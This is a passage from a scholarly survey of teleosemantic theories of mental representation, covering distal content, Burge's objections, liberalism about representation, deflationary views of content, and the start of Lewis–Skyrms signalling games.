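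He also requires that a state represent the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive. He needs this condition because something on the retina is always present if we allow long disjunctions, such as *an image of two degrees or of three degrees or of four*. If two causes are equally natural, the state represents the more immediate one. The toad that hunts red insects therefore represents red and not potassium.

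Garson objects that a constancy mechanism is only one way for many different stimuli to produce the same state. Dretske had already given the general argument, and Schulte gives no reason to restrict it. Schulte could reply that he is explaining perception, whereas the rat's snake-state combines several senses. Garson also objects that the naturalness condition is ad hoc, because nothing else in the theory leads us to expect it. That may be true, but the preference for causes that are not long lists is not confined to theories of content.

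Balthazar raises a more serious difficulty. A constancy mechanism has to rely on some feature of the stimulation, and that feature may be as constant as the object. The light a surface sends to the eye equals the light falling on it multiplied by its reflectance, the proportion it reflects. A white object in dim light can therefore send as much light as a grey one in bright light, and the visual system has to tell them apart. One early hypothesis was that the system treats as white whichever surface sends the most light. Suppose surface A is white, with a reflectance of 1, and surface B beside it is grey, with a reflectance of 0.5.

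| Lighting | Light falling on A and B | Light sent by A and B | Surface that looks white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and even | 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | A |
| Dim and even | 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | A |
| Uneven | 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | B |

The system gets A right in both kinds of even lighting, though the light from A is half as strong in one as in the other. In uneven lighting it wrongly sees B as white. But whenever it correctly sees a surface as white, the light from that surface is also the brightest in the scene. Being the brightest is a proximal condition that is always present in the normal cases and isn't a disjunctive list, so Schulte's requirements don't exclude it.

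He might say that a surface's colour is more natural than a relation between patches of light. Balthazar replies that the causes of colour are relational too, since an electron absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between two energy levels. Balthazar admits that real visual systems are far more complicated than this one, but expects them to rely on some feature of the stimulation in the same way.

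In the third row of the table, the system is wrong about B if the state represents white, but right if it represents the brightest patch. Selection would have favoured responding to the brightest patch as a means of responding to white surfaces, so Neander's second clause implies that the state represents white, which is the answer most of us would want. But the same clause also moved the content from red to potassium. A good solution has to let a state represent something beyond the light without making it represent something as remote as potassium, and so far the proposals that manage one have trouble with the other.

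### Shea's combination of information and use

Shea argued in 2007 that Millikan's theory needed a condition on a representation's inputs as well as its outputs. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) develops a fuller theory that gives information and use equal weight. He begins with what a system achieves. These outcomes may be movements, actions or the consequences of actions. Systems that represent usually have three features together.

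Their outcomes are robust, meaning that the system produces them in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. If a plant closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, that outcome is not robust. If it also closes them when the light changes, the outcome is barely robust.

The outcomes are also stabilised, either by natural selection or learning, or because they helped the system itself to survive. *Representation in Cognitive Science* gives the example of earthworms, which make the soil more suitable for themselves by working through it. Shea also allows functions that come from design, so a representational system does not need a history of stabilisation.

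Finally, the system produces these outcomes using internal components that have exploitable relations to the world. Some of these relations are correlations, in which one state makes another more probable. Others are structural correspondences, in which relations among the components mirror relations among things outside. Suppose a rat has one brain cell for each place in its territory, and strong connections link the cells for neighbouring places. Each cell's activity correlates with the rat's being in a certain place, and the pattern of connections corresponds to the layout of the territory. The rat exploits this correspondence only if it uses the connections, for example by following them to plan its way home.

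Neander also requires that similarities among perceptual states mirror similarities among the things they represent. This is meant to explain how someone could see a shade of blue that no ancestor ever saw. For Shea, though, structural correspondence is one of several relations that can give a state its content, which is partly why he calls his theory "varitel semantics."

Both information and use determine which relation fixes a representation's content. The activity of a cell in the rat's brain correlates with the rat's location, but also with patterns of light on its retina and no doubt with much else. The relation that fixes the content helps explain how the rat achieves its stabilised outcomes, such as getting home. The rat gets home because its cells correlate with places, even if they correlate more closely with light. This account handles distal content much as Millikan's does, by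 appealing to what explains success, but it doesn't divide the animal into a producer and a consumer. That is an advantage when the account is applied to brains, because almost every part of a brain both sends signals to other parts and receives signals from them.

It may also bring back some of Millikan's problems. Many conditions contribute to any success, and critics wonder whether Shea's contents would become too specific, as hers were said to be. Michael Rescorla and others find his requirements for being a representation too weak. The plant that closes its flowers in response to both light and temperature illustrates their worry, although it would still have to meet Shea's other conditions. Frances Egan thinks the account leaves contents with nothing to explain, and Shea responds to this charge in his replies to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*.

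### Tracking and error

Papineau's example of nervous vervets shows how much these theories differ on tracking. Suppose an eagle is overhead at one moment in a thousand, and one alarm call in twenty coincides with an eagle. On Dretske's strict definition, the call does not indicate eagles unless channel conditions exclude all the false alarms. On Shea's account, the call carries information that monkeys can exploit, because it raises the probability of an eagle fiftyfold, from 0.001 to 0.05, even though nineteen calls in twenty are false.

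Neander's theory requires no particular success rate. The content of the perceptual state behind the call depends on what property the monkeys' visual systems were responding to when selection favoured them. If it was a large, dark shape overhead, the state represents a large, dark shape, and a monkey that responds to a passing aeroplane has seen correctly, even if it runs for cover needlessly. The same applies to Haugeland's birds, which respond to yellow. Neander allows for error when something without the right property triggers the state, as in illusions of colour contrast, odd viewing conditions or damage to the brain. But on her theory, many things we would ordinarily call an animal's mistakes are accurate perceptions with unfortunate results.

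All three theories also have difficulty with a mistake that every member of a species makes all the time. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, takes seriously the possibility that nothing is really coloured. If so, our experiences of colour are wrong in the same way every time. But if nothing has ever been red, no visual system can have responded to redness. Neander allows that there may be no colours, only "kolors", her name for whatever properties our visual systems have the function of responding to. Our experiences would then represent kolors, mostly accurately. Mendelovici and Bourget (2020), in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality*, treat colour as a hard case for her for this sort of reason. A defender of Neander can answer that we don't know just from having an experience which property it represents.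 That won't convince anyone who is sure that the experience presents redness itself.

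## Accuracy as a standard of its own: Burge's objection

Dretske, Neander, Millikan and Papineau disagree about which biological functions give a state its content, but they all think that some do. Tyler Burge denies this. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), a study of perception, he argues that representation is a basic psychological kind. A perceptual state can by its nature be accurate or inaccurate, and Burge thinks this needs no explanation in terms of information, causes or functions. Perceptual psychology is a successful science that relies on the notion of accuracy, and he finds this notion no more mysterious than the notions other sciences use. He calls theories that try to explain accuracy in simpler terms "deflationary".

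Agustín Vicente explains in *Burge on representation and biological function* that Burge regards accuracy as a natural standard, which applies to a state whether or not anybody accepts the standard. Burge denies only that it is biological.

### Two kinds of success

Biological functions have to do with fitness, which is a practical matter, but Burge writes that "accuracy is not in itself a practical value". Consider a state that occurs in an animal's brain when a predator is near. Its occurring at the right time does nothing by itself to keep the animal alive. The animal survives because the state makes it run, so Burge takes the state's function to be starting the escape, not detecting the predator. Vicente sets out the argument in three steps:

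1. Doing F is a biological function of a state R if and only if R's doing F is a selected effect.
2. R's causing the animal to flee is a selected effect, but R's representing accurately is not.
3. So representing accurately is not a biological function of R.

Burge allows that accurate perception usually helps an animal, and even that its needs and evolutionary history help determine what its perceptions are about. But he thinks there is a "root mismatch" between accuracy and usefulness to the animal, because a state can have one without the other.

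Burge imagines an animal like a rabbit whose alarm state usually goes off when there is no predator. Each alarm makes the animal run, and the exercise keeps it strong and quick, which helps it escape when a predator does come. A false alarm is an error of representation, but he sees no biological failure in it.

Accuracy can also be useless. Peter Graham, in *The Function of Perception* (2014), describes a creature whose ancestors gradually stopped moving. It has no predators, feeds like a plant and reproduces asexually. It still perceives its surroundings accurately, but its perceptions do not affect its behaviour and have not done so in its recent evolutionary past, so they contribute nothing to its fitness.

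### Accuracy as a condition of success

A teleosemanticist can agree with Burge that accuracy is not itself the function of the rabbit's alarm. On Papineau's account, the alarm's function is to guide behaviour that suits the presence of a predator, and the alarm is accurate if there is one.

This handles the rabbit fairly well. Running has two benefits, exercise and escape. The rabbit gets exercise whether or not a predator is there, so that benefit cannot explain why the alarm represents predators. It escapes from a predator only if there is one, so the history of escapes can give the alarm its content. A false alarm that leads to useful exercise is therefore still false. It can be false without anything in the rabbit malfunctioning, just as Toribio miscounted the steps without her eyes malfunctioning. If exercise were the only benefit that explained why the state exists, the theory would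 imply that the state doesn't represent predators, which seems right.

Vicente questions whether the alarm means *danger*. If it means *sound nearby*, many of the supposedly false alarms are true. But he concedes that this doesn't solve the problem, because such an animal would also flee from shadows and sudden movements. The animal might do well to overreact to whatever these have in common.

Burge would reply that dealing successfully with a predator differs from accurately detecting one. The two concepts do differ, but the teleosemanticist offers a theory of what accuracy consists in. To refute that theory, Burge needs a case in which a state has accuracy conditions without any suitable function.

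Graham's immobile creature may be such a case. If functions depend on recent selection, its visual states no longer have any, and a teleosemanticist must say that they have stopped representing, just as penguins' flippers have stopped being for flight. Describing the creature as seeing accurately assumes the point in dispute, but denying that it sees accurately still counts against the theory. Its visual system might process light exactly as its ancestors' did, and a perceptual psychologist would presumably describe both in the same way.

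### Graham's defence of accuracy as a function

Graham thinks that accuracy can be a biological function. On his reading, Burge assumes that a trait's capacity can be a function only if it promotes fitness in itself, but very few capacities do. A polar bear's white fur matches the snow, which hides the bear from its prey and so helps it eat. Matching the snow is therefore one of the fur's functions, even though it promotes fitness only indirectly. If functions had to promote fitness in themselves, hearts would not have the function of pumping blood, since moving a fluid around does not in itself promote fitness.

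Accurate perception can contribute to fitness in the same indirect way. An animal that correctly represents a predator as present but gets its location wrong may run straight towards it. As for the rabbit, Graham replies that a trait can have several functions, as the tongue helps us both to eat and to talk. A false alarm may give the animal exercise but fail to represent its surroundings accurately. Similarly, if producing sperm helped to keep the testes healthy, sperm that never fertilised an egg would still have failed at one of their functions.

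Graham distinguishes being effective from being reliable. An alarm that goes off nearly every time a predator is present is effective, even if most alarms are false. He thinks most human perception is also reliable, and cites the vision scientist Stephen Palmer, who holds that vision is useful because it is so accurate.

However, Graham is not defending teleosemantics, and he is willing to accept, at least for the sake of argument, that content does not reduce to function. A teleosemanticist also could not simply borrow his explanation. If selection favoured visual states because they were accurate, they must already have had contents, so selection for accuracy cannot be the source of those contents.

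Vicente avoids this circle by following Dretske. Suppose an internal state tends to occur when something nearby suddenly changes. It comes to cause fleeing, and selection preserves it because the fleeing is beneficial. Vicente argues that this single process gives the state two functions, to cause fleeing and to indicate sudden changes. Before selection, the state was neither right nor wrong. Afterwards, it can perform either function while failing at the other, as happens in Burge's example.

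Indicating a change is not an effect of the state, so Vicente must accept that some biological functions are not selected effects, contrary to the first step of the argument. Neander's response functions may make this concession unnecessary, because producing a state in response to a change is something a sensory system does.

Vicente also points out that the argument is a problem for Burge's own view of simple senses. Burge accepts that sense organs have the biological function of carrying information. But carrying information doesn't feed or protect an animal any more than accuracy does. If the mismatch with fitness prevents accuracy from being a biological function, the same should be true of carrying information.

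### The charge of liberalism

Burge's second objection is that teleosemantic theories count too many things as representing. He distinguishes perceiving from merely sensing. Bacteria respond to light, oxygen and magnetic fields in ways that help them survive, and plants respond to their surroundings too, but Burge denies that they perceive anything. He thinks we should attribute representations to an organism only if doing so helps explain something in a distinctively psychological way. Teleosemantic theories, he argues, attribute them to bacteria and plants, where they explain nothing. Philosophers call this the charge of liberalism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* trace similar complaints to Kim Sterelny and William Ramsey.

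Schulte's example of the hormone vasopressin shows why the charge is serious. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the hypothalamus, a part of the brain, triggers the release of vasopressin, and the kidneys respond by returning more water to the blood. The hypothalamus seems to be a producer in Millikan's sense and the kidneys a consumer, so her theory appears to imply that vasopressin represents the blood as too concentrated. But we can already explain what triggers the hormone, what it does to the kidneys and why selection favoured the arrangement. Saying that the hormone also represents something seems to add nothing to this explanation.

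Graham suggests that Burge's two objections are connected. If accuracy consisted only in fulfilling a function of carrying information, perception would be the same kind of thing as a bacterium's response to light, and Burge wants to distinguish the two. Vicente replies that they could differ in kind even if representation is reducible. Perceptual systems might have the biological function of doing something that simple senses can't.

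Marc Artiga accepts the liberal result. In *Liberal Representationalism*, he holds that genuine representations occur even in cognitively unsophisticated organisms, and he thinks that Burge's argument about explanatory value assumes what Burge needs to prove. In later work, Artiga extends the view to many detectors in plants and bacteria. His examples include the Venus flytrap, which closes when an insect touches tiny hairs on its leaves, and mosquitoes that find people by following carbon dioxide, heat and chemicals in sweat. Shea is more moderate and requires robust outcomes, but his theory still seems to attribute representations to many plants and bacteria.

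Schulte answers Artiga in *Challenging Liberal Representationalism* (2019). Artiga mainly attacks the argument that a causal explanation of an organism's behaviour excludes a representational one. That argument looks too strong, since a complete account of someone's neurons would then exclude explanations that mention beliefs. But Schulte thinks liberals face a different explanatory challenge, which Artiga has not met. At the least, they need to explain what we learn about the flytrap by saying that it represents an insect.

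### Perceptual constancy

Other teleosemanticists would rather raise the threshold for representation. Burge has already suggested where to put it, because he thinks that perceptual constancies are the mark of genuine perception. Size constancy, like that of the toad's cells, relies on a simple relation. For small angles,

height ≈ distance × visual angle,

where the visual angle, measured in radians, is the angle the object takes up in the field of view. If a friend walks from three metres away to six, the distance doubles, the angle halves, and their product stays the same, so your friend doesn't seem to shrink. Your visual system has to combine the size of the image with cues to distance, such as how much of the floor lies between you. A light-sensitive cell that simply fires more when more light reaches it does nothing comparable.

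Burge argues in *Perception* (2014) that the simplest animals known to have such constancies are certain arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. Schulte, who also uses constancies to explain distal content, builds Burge's criterion into a teleosemantic theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires the producer of a sensory representation to have a constancy mechanism, and holds that other representations presuppose sensory ones. This makes his theory no more liberal than Burge's about what counts as a representation.

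The requirement also helps to explain why representations are worth mentioning. When a piping plover sees a predator near its nest, it performs a display to distract the predator. We could describe the exact pattern of light that triggered one display, but many other patterns would have triggered it too. Saying that the bird saw a predator identifies what these patterns have in common. On a simplified picture of vasopressin, only one kind of stimulus triggers its release, so mentioning a representation would add nothing comparable.

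But constancy may be too strict a requirement. Smelling a particular flower's scent in the hive can prompt a honeybee to fly to a place where it has found such flowers before. The bee may detect the scent in only one way, from a certain mixture of chemicals at its antennae, yet its response depends on memory and can change with experience. Burge denies that smell usually represents anything, so he might deny that the bee's state is a representation. A theory that counts it as one needs a threshold other than constancy.

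### The active consumer

Patrick Butlin focuses on how the bee uses the scent. He argues that a sensory state without a constancy mechanism can still be a representation if it has what he calls an active consumer. Such a consumer has separate processes for generating behaviour and for coordinating that behaviour with conditions in the world. For example, when ants smell an alarm chemical, they rush towards its source. They also run on many other occasions, so the mechanism that moves their legs is separate from the one that detects the chemical. We can therefore explain how ants run without mentioning the chemical, and mention it to explain why they run towards a particular place at a particular time. The kidneys have no such separation, because the hormone acts on part of the mechanism that returns water to the blood.

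A cause of some behaviour does not count as a representation just because something else could cause the same behaviour. If a second hormone could also make the kidneys return water, vasopressin would still work the same way, and we would have no better reason to call it a representation.

Butlin's test is harder to apply inside a brain. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, seems to represent how rewarding various outcomes would be. The brain uses these values to calculate which action is best. If the behaviour is the calculation, there may be no separate mechanism that generates it. If the behaviour is the movement that follows, the motor system generates it and the orbitofrontal activity passes the test. Butlin prefers to look at the movement, but the test doesn't specify which behaviour to choose.

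### What representations would have to explain

Experiments could test whether either threshold marks a real gain in explanation. To test for constancy, an experimenter should vary the stimulation and the object separately. If a plover responds to foxes at new distances, from new angles and in new light, the claim that it sees a fox predicts those responses, while a list of past triggers does not. The experimenter would also need to rule out that the plover is responding to a single feature of the light present every time, such as the brightest patch in Balthazar's example.

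Mistakes provide a sharper test. Suppose an animal judges size by combining visual angle with distance. If we make an object appear twice as far away without changing its image, the animal should treat it as about twice as large. We might predict from a list of triggers that the animal will respond, but not how large its mistake will be. To test for an active consumer, an experimenter could keep a flower's scent the same and change where the bee has found flowers with that scent. If the bee then flies somewhere else, its response depends on what it has learned as well as the scent.

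A sceptic may say that all this shows only a sensitivity to distant things, such as foxes, as well as to light. That description is reasonable when there is a fox, but when the plover mistakes a log for one, it may still try to lead the log away from its nest, even though there is no fox for it to be sensitive to. The sceptic can say that the bird is in a state whose function is to occur when there is a predator, and that this time the state has occurred without one. But a teleosemanticist would say that being in such a state is misrepresenting the log as a predator.

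## Views that reject content or treat it as a convenience

The sceptic about the plover accepts the bird's history and functions but will not say that the bird has represented anything. Several philosophers have defended positions of this kind, but they differ in what they reject.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that basic minds, which include those of animals without language, have no content at all. Frances Egan holds that the internal states are real, but that content is a description researchers give them because it is useful. William Ramsey accepts mental representations, but argues that many of the states scientists call by that name do not represent anything. Burge's complaint that content explains nothing about bacteria is closer to Ramsey's view than to the others. Hutto and Myin allow that a person's belief that it is raining can have genuine content, because the believer takes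 part in a community of speakers. Egan regards even the content of that belief as a way of describing the believer.

### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin are enactivists, who explain cognition through an animal's interaction with its surroundings. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they challenge naturalists to explain how any state comes to be true or false, which they call the hard problem of content. A tree's rings covary with its age, but that doesn't make the rings true or false. Hutto and Myin accept that selection has given animals states that vary with things outside them and guide behaviour. But they argue that a state can have the function of guiding a response without having the function of representing things as being a certain way.

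Hutto and Myin add an argument from Jerry Fodor. Suppose thirst evolved because it led animals to water. Water is H₂O, so thirst also evolved because it led animals to H₂O. Explanations by selection are extensional, meaning that they stay true when we replace one description of a thing with another description of the same thing. Reports of belief are not extensional, since a child can believe that there is water in a glass without believing that there is H₂O in it. They think that content always presents a thing in a particular way, and that selection cannot settle which way.

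Hutto and Myin conclude that we must give up either naturalism or the claim that basic minds have content, and they give up the claim about content. They still allow that a frog's state has a biological function, so it can be directed at flies and can misfire. But they hold that content that can be true or false arises only with social practices of making claims.

*Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain 2022) defends Millikan's theory by separating two demands in the objection. Mann and Pain argue that the theory meets the first, which is to explain how states can be true or false. They argue that it doesn't have to meet the second, which is to explain how states can present the same thing in different ways.

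On truth, they concede that some theories try to build content by adding functions to covariation, and they leave Dretske and Neander to defend that approach. Millikan's theory does not start from covariation. Biologists call a natural sign such as smoke a cue, and an animal that relies on it is merely taking advantage of it. A signal exists for its users, and the way its sender and receiver evolved together determines what it should correspond to. A signal is false when nothing in the world matches it, whereas a cue can be misread but not false. A signal can also be true by accident. If a cell in a frog's eye fires at random just as a fly goes past, the signal is true, and we can explain the frog's meal as luck.

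Some critics deny that this amounts to truth. Michael Rescorla accepts that such signals can fail, but denies that this kind of failure makes them false. Mann and Pain reply that he never explains what more falsity would require. Haugeland gives a more specific argument. He supposes that his birds, which avoid yellow butterflies, also avoid ones with red and green stripes, although the striped ones are good to eat. Every healthy bird reacts this way, so Haugeland sees no basis for saying that the species mistakes the stripes for yellow. He thinks a creature can make such a mistake only if it expects objects to have stable properties that it could check in more than one way, as we might check a butterfly's colour by eye and then with an instrument.

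Mann and Pain suggest that this expectation might depend on functions, perhaps ones that come from learning or culture. They have not shown that it does, but Millikan's theory can explain the birds' error without that suggestion. Avoiding a butterfly helped the birds' ancestors when the butterfly was poisonous, so the state that makes birds avoid butterflies represents poison. It is therefore false whenever a harmless striped butterfly triggers it, however many birds make the same error.

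Mann and Pain point out that the dispute about frogs starts to look verbal at this point. Both sides accept that the two systems evolved together, that a signal passes between them, and that its function sets a standard for it. They disagree about whether to call the signal true. A real difference might remain over intensionality, the demand that content involve a particular way of presenting things.

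Mann and Pain give the example of a man called Fred, who reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died and is only mildly interested. Later his grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a much-loved neighbour, has died, and Fred is upset. Twain and Clemens were the same man, so Fred's two beliefs have the same truth condition. Followers of Gottlob Frege infer that content must include something besides truth conditions, which they call a mode of presentation. Millikan instead explains the difference through unicepts, mental structures that help a thinker recognise a thing again and store information about it. On her view, Fred has two unicepts for one man, only one of which is connected with his neighbour, so his beliefs have the same content but different vehicles.

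The cost of this answer is that Fred learned nothing new from the grocer, at least as far as content goes, and many people will find that hard to accept. The answer is more convincing for frogs. A frog doesn't have two names for a fly, so its behaviour gives us no reason to look for modes of presentation. Hutto and Myin themselves accept that a notion of content without them could work. Their case against content in frogs then depends on the claim about truth, which Millikan's theory seems able to meet. (Being a fly and being small and dark are another matter, because these are different properties that often go together, and a teleosemanticist does need to choose between them.)

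### Computation and gloss

Egan also rejects the search for a special relation that gives states their content, but she sees no need to stop talking about representations. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, which summarises her 2025 book, she holds that a state's content is not essential to it, since the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. She also holds that people always attribute content to a state for some purpose.

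One of her examples comes from David Marr's theory of vision. On this theory, an early stage of vision smooths the image and then computes how the light changes across it. The function is

∇²(G ∗ I),

where I is the intensity of the light at each point, G is a bell-shaped function that blurs the image, and ∇², the Laplacian, measures how sharply the rate of change itself changes. We can see what this achieves by leaving out the blurring and taking a single row of six points with intensities 2, 2, 2, 8, 8 and 8. For each point that has a neighbour on both sides, add the two neighbours and subtract twice the point's own value. The results are 0, 6, −6 and 0. The change of sign, from 6 to −6, falls exactly where the light jumps from 2 to 8.

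This calculation involves no edges, and it would work just as well on a row of sound levels. Egan thinks that to explain how we find edges, we need the function, the mechanism that computes it and some general facts about our environment, such as that light tends to change abruptly where one object ends and another begins. Given these facts, computing the function is enough to find most edges. If we then describe the output as representing an edge, we add what Egan calls a gloss, an informal description that connects the mechanism to the capacity we wanted to explain. The gloss lets us sort the mechanism's runs into accurate ones and mistakes, which is useful because we already think of seeing as something that can go right or wrong. A critic might object that psychology then begins with representation after all. Egan replies that we can describe what needs explaining in representational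 terms without using those terms in the explanation.

She does allow that the inputs and outputs have "mathematical contents", the numbers that the function takes and returns. But she compares assigning these contents to measurement. We can map masses to numbers in a way that captures real relations among the masses, yet a pebble that weighs seven grams has no special connection with the number seven. Similarly, mapping brain states to numbers captures how those states cause one another, and she sees little point in asking whether the neurons really represent the numbers. The function is essential to the explanation, but even here we use the word "represent" for convenience.

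*Troubles with mathematical contents* objects that mathematical contents do not meet the usual demands on a theory of content, such as determinacy. Egan could reply that she is offering only a mapping, but then it is unclear why she calls it content, a question Orlandi (2026) raises in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*. Orlandi also questions whether a state that did the same calculation in hearing would be the same kind of state. Whether an aneroid barometer is an altimeter or a tyre gauge depends on the system it belongs to and what it is for, and a teleosemanticist would say much the same about the brain.

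Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, make a related argument about vehicles, which Egan regards as real. They argue that attributing content is too central to identifying vehicles to be a gloss outside the theory. For example, if a researcher picks out a group of cells as a unit because they represent edges, the gloss has helped determine what the theory is about. Egan could answer that the researcher actually relied on a correlation between the cells and edges.

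### What content explains

Shea thinks we have reason to posit content because it explains success and failure. A rat finds food when it represents the food's location correctly and goes hungry when it misrepresents it. As in the plover's case, the same explanation covers many different patterns of light, and it also covers many sequences of steps. If someone says that correlations and functions could explain all this without content, Shea replies that the dispute is then only about the label "representation".

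Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, agrees that a list of light patterns and muscle movements would miss something. But she thinks we can supply what is missing by saying that one internal state correlates with the location and leads to the right movements. In her view, saying that the state also represents the location adds nothing. She denies that the disagreement is only about what to call "content", because Shea uses content to explain things that she thinks other facts explain. She also argues that he can single out one correlation as the content only by preferring simple, transparent explanations, and that this preference is the theorist's, not the rat's.

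In his reply to the reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea gives the example of a rat at a certain place in a maze. The activity of one of its brain cells correlates with being at that place, with a black dot on the floor there and with the angles between the visible landmarks. The rat has learned to set off in a certain direction from that place because this direction leads to food. The dot and the angles were signs of where the rat was, but they contributed nothing to getting the food. Similarly, larger objects tend to be heavier, but their mass tips the scales, not their size. Shea concludes that the content depends on which condition caused the behaviour to persist, not on what anyone finds easy to understand.

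He also argues that correlations can help explain why an animal reliably produces some outcome, but not why that outcome counts as a success. A rat may reliably reach the food and leave footprints, but only reaching the food counts as a success, because the history of learning and selection favoured it.

This is a good answer to anyone who offers correlations alone, but Egan can include the history in her explanation too. The question is then whether having the right correlations and history gives a state content. A teleosemanticist can compare content to the temperature of a gas. The molecules' motion explains whatever the temperature explains, but we don't conclude that temperature is only a gloss, because it depends on the motion in a definite way. Likewise, if a state's content consists in its history and correlations, the content explains whatever they explain. The comparison fails if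 the history and correlations don't determine the content, as Egan thinks is the case for the frog. Orlandi replies that our difficulty in choosing between a few candidates does not show that the frog represents nothing, or that we can assign it any content we like.

*Deflating deflationism about mental representation*, a radical enactivist response to Egan, argues that if talk of representation is only convenient labelling, we have lost our main reason for positing representations and should conclude that some cognition has no content. Egan would keep the vehicles, since they explain behaviour, and would regard refusing to call them representations as a choice of words.

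### Ramsey's test for detectors

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey asks what a state must do to function as a representation. He argues that responding selectively to something is not enough, although neuroscientists often describe a cell as representing whatever it selectively responds to. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito, 2020) illustrates his point with skin, which darkens in the sun but does not represent the sun. Once we know what sets off a detector and what it causes, it is hard to see what calling it a representation adds.

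Requiring a function as well doesn't obviously help. A tan gives some protection against further sunlight, so selection may well have favoured skin that darkens in response to sunlight. Millikan can exclude the tan because it protects the skin directly, without a consumer that uses it as a guide. But vasopressin and the signal from a frog's eye both seem to have consumers.

The most common reply focuses on states that work like maps. According to Ramstead and colleagues, the most popular accounts now rely on structural correspondences, like the one between a rat's place cells and its territory. An animal can use such a structure to detect errors, or to plan around things it isn't currently sensing. Suppose a resting rat's place cells fire in a certain order, and the rat then follows the corresponding route to food. The correspondence between the cells and the maze would explain why this order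 leads to food, while a list of what normally triggers each cell would not.

This reply supports attributing content to the rat's map, but not to the simpler signals on which much of teleosemantics rests. A teleosemanticist might defend content in simpler signals by pointing out that it explains mistakes, such as a frog snapping at a shadow. But we can explain mistakes in the vasopressin system without calling the hormone false. Some tumours release it when the body doesn't need it, and the kidneys then retain too much water. To pass Ramsey's test, a simple signal therefore seems to need something more than a function and the possibility of error, for example Schulte's constancy mechanism or Butlin's active consumer.

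### How representation begins

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) grants that teleosemantics may explain which content a state has, but denies that it explains how anything came to have content in the first place. Wu raises the problem partly because large language models perform well without clearly having made the transition from not representing to representing. Wu accepts that natural selection involves no representation, but argues that a state qualifies for content only if other parts of the system already use it in an organised way, and that this kind of use belongs to systems that already represent. Explaining the organisation would then require some earlier representational organisation, and so on. If the earlier organisation is innate, its evolution still has to be explained.

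The charge of circularity depends on how we describe the use. Wu describes the organisation as one that uses its states "as guiding representations", and a theory that started from that description would be circular. But Millikan's consumers only have to respond to a state in a way that tends to be beneficial. Mann and Pain explicitly avoid building any meaning into the word "signal" for this reason.

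A simple swimming organism might contain a chemical whose level happens to vary with the light. A mutation then makes the chemical affect how the organism turns, so that it tends to swim towards light, where there is more food. Its descendants inherit the connection and do well because of it. At first the chemical had causes and effects but no function. Once selection has preserved the connection, the chemical has a function that depends on its matching the light, and on Millikan's theory it can now misrepresent. None of the earlier stages required a representation. There may be no exact moment when the chemical began to represent light, but there was probably no exact moment when the first heart appeared either.

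Wu anticipates an appeal to physical facts and replies that we would still need to explain why the physical states count as representations. Teleosemanticists answer that the states count as representations because they have a particular kind of history and use. Hutto and Myin reject that explanation, but they argue that it leaves out truth, not that it is circular. If every account of what representation consists in presupposed representation, no reductive theory could succeed.

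Wu's question is harder to answer for more sophisticated states. Wu asks about states that typically support inference and whose errors count as failures within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement. The swimming organism may have no such states. Teleosemanticists still have to explain how some of its descendants came to have beliefs they could combine and revise.

Signals between animals also raise a smaller puzzle. If a sender and a receiver each evolved to suit the other, it can seem that neither could have evolved first. One possible answer is that signals began as cues, which inform other animals without having evolved to do so. Suppose beavers once splashed only because they dived in a hurry. Other beavers could have benefited from diving at the sound before any beaver had evolved to make it as a warning, and selection could then have favoured louder splashes.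 This gives a possible order of events, but it doesn't explain when such an arrangement would spread and remain stable.

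## Signalling games as a model of meaning

Louder splashes could spread among beavers only if senders and receivers both gained from them. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described a simple game that makes this condition precise. The book defends an idea that W. V. Quine had attacked, that words have their meanings by convention. Lewis began with simple cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code, in which one lantern meant that the British were coming by land and two meant by sea (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*).

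### Lewis's game

A sender sees the state of the world but can only send a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and then acts. Exactly one act is right for each state. Both players get a payoff of 1 if the receiver does the right act, and 0 otherwise. The two players correspond to Millikan's producer and consumer.

The simplest version has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. The sender needs a rule for which signal to send in each state, and the receiver needs a rule for which act to do after each signal. Each has four possible rules, and the table gives the average payoff for every combination.

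| Sender's rule | Receiver does act 1 on signal 1, act 2 on signal 2 | Receiver does act 2 on signal 1, act 1 on signal 2 | Receiver always does act 1 | Receiver always does act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 in state 1, signal 2 in state 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Signal 2 in state 1, signal 1 in state 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always signal 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always signal 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

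A pair of rules is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own rule. Lewis called the two combinations with a payoff of 1 signalling systems. They are strict equilibria, because a player who changes only their own rule does worse. In a pooling equilibrium, the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal. Both succeed half the time by luck, and neither can do better by changing only their own rule.

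The two signalling systems work equally well, and nothing about signal 1 suits it better to state 1 than to state 2, so its meaning is in this sense conventional. But Lewis assumed that the players were rational and had common knowledge of their situation. As Godfrey-Smith (2012) points out in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, such players already have thoughts with content, which limited the model's influence on philosophers who wanted to explain content naturalistically.

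### Selection and learning in place of reason

Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, a draft of his 2010 book, replaces rational choice with natural selection or trial-and-error learning. For selection he uses the replicator equation,

dp(A)/dt = p(A) [U(A) − U],

where p(A) is the proportion of the population that uses strategy A, U(A) is the average payoff to A, and U is the average payoff in the whole population. A strategy spreads if it does better than average. The equation can describe imitation as well as reproduction.

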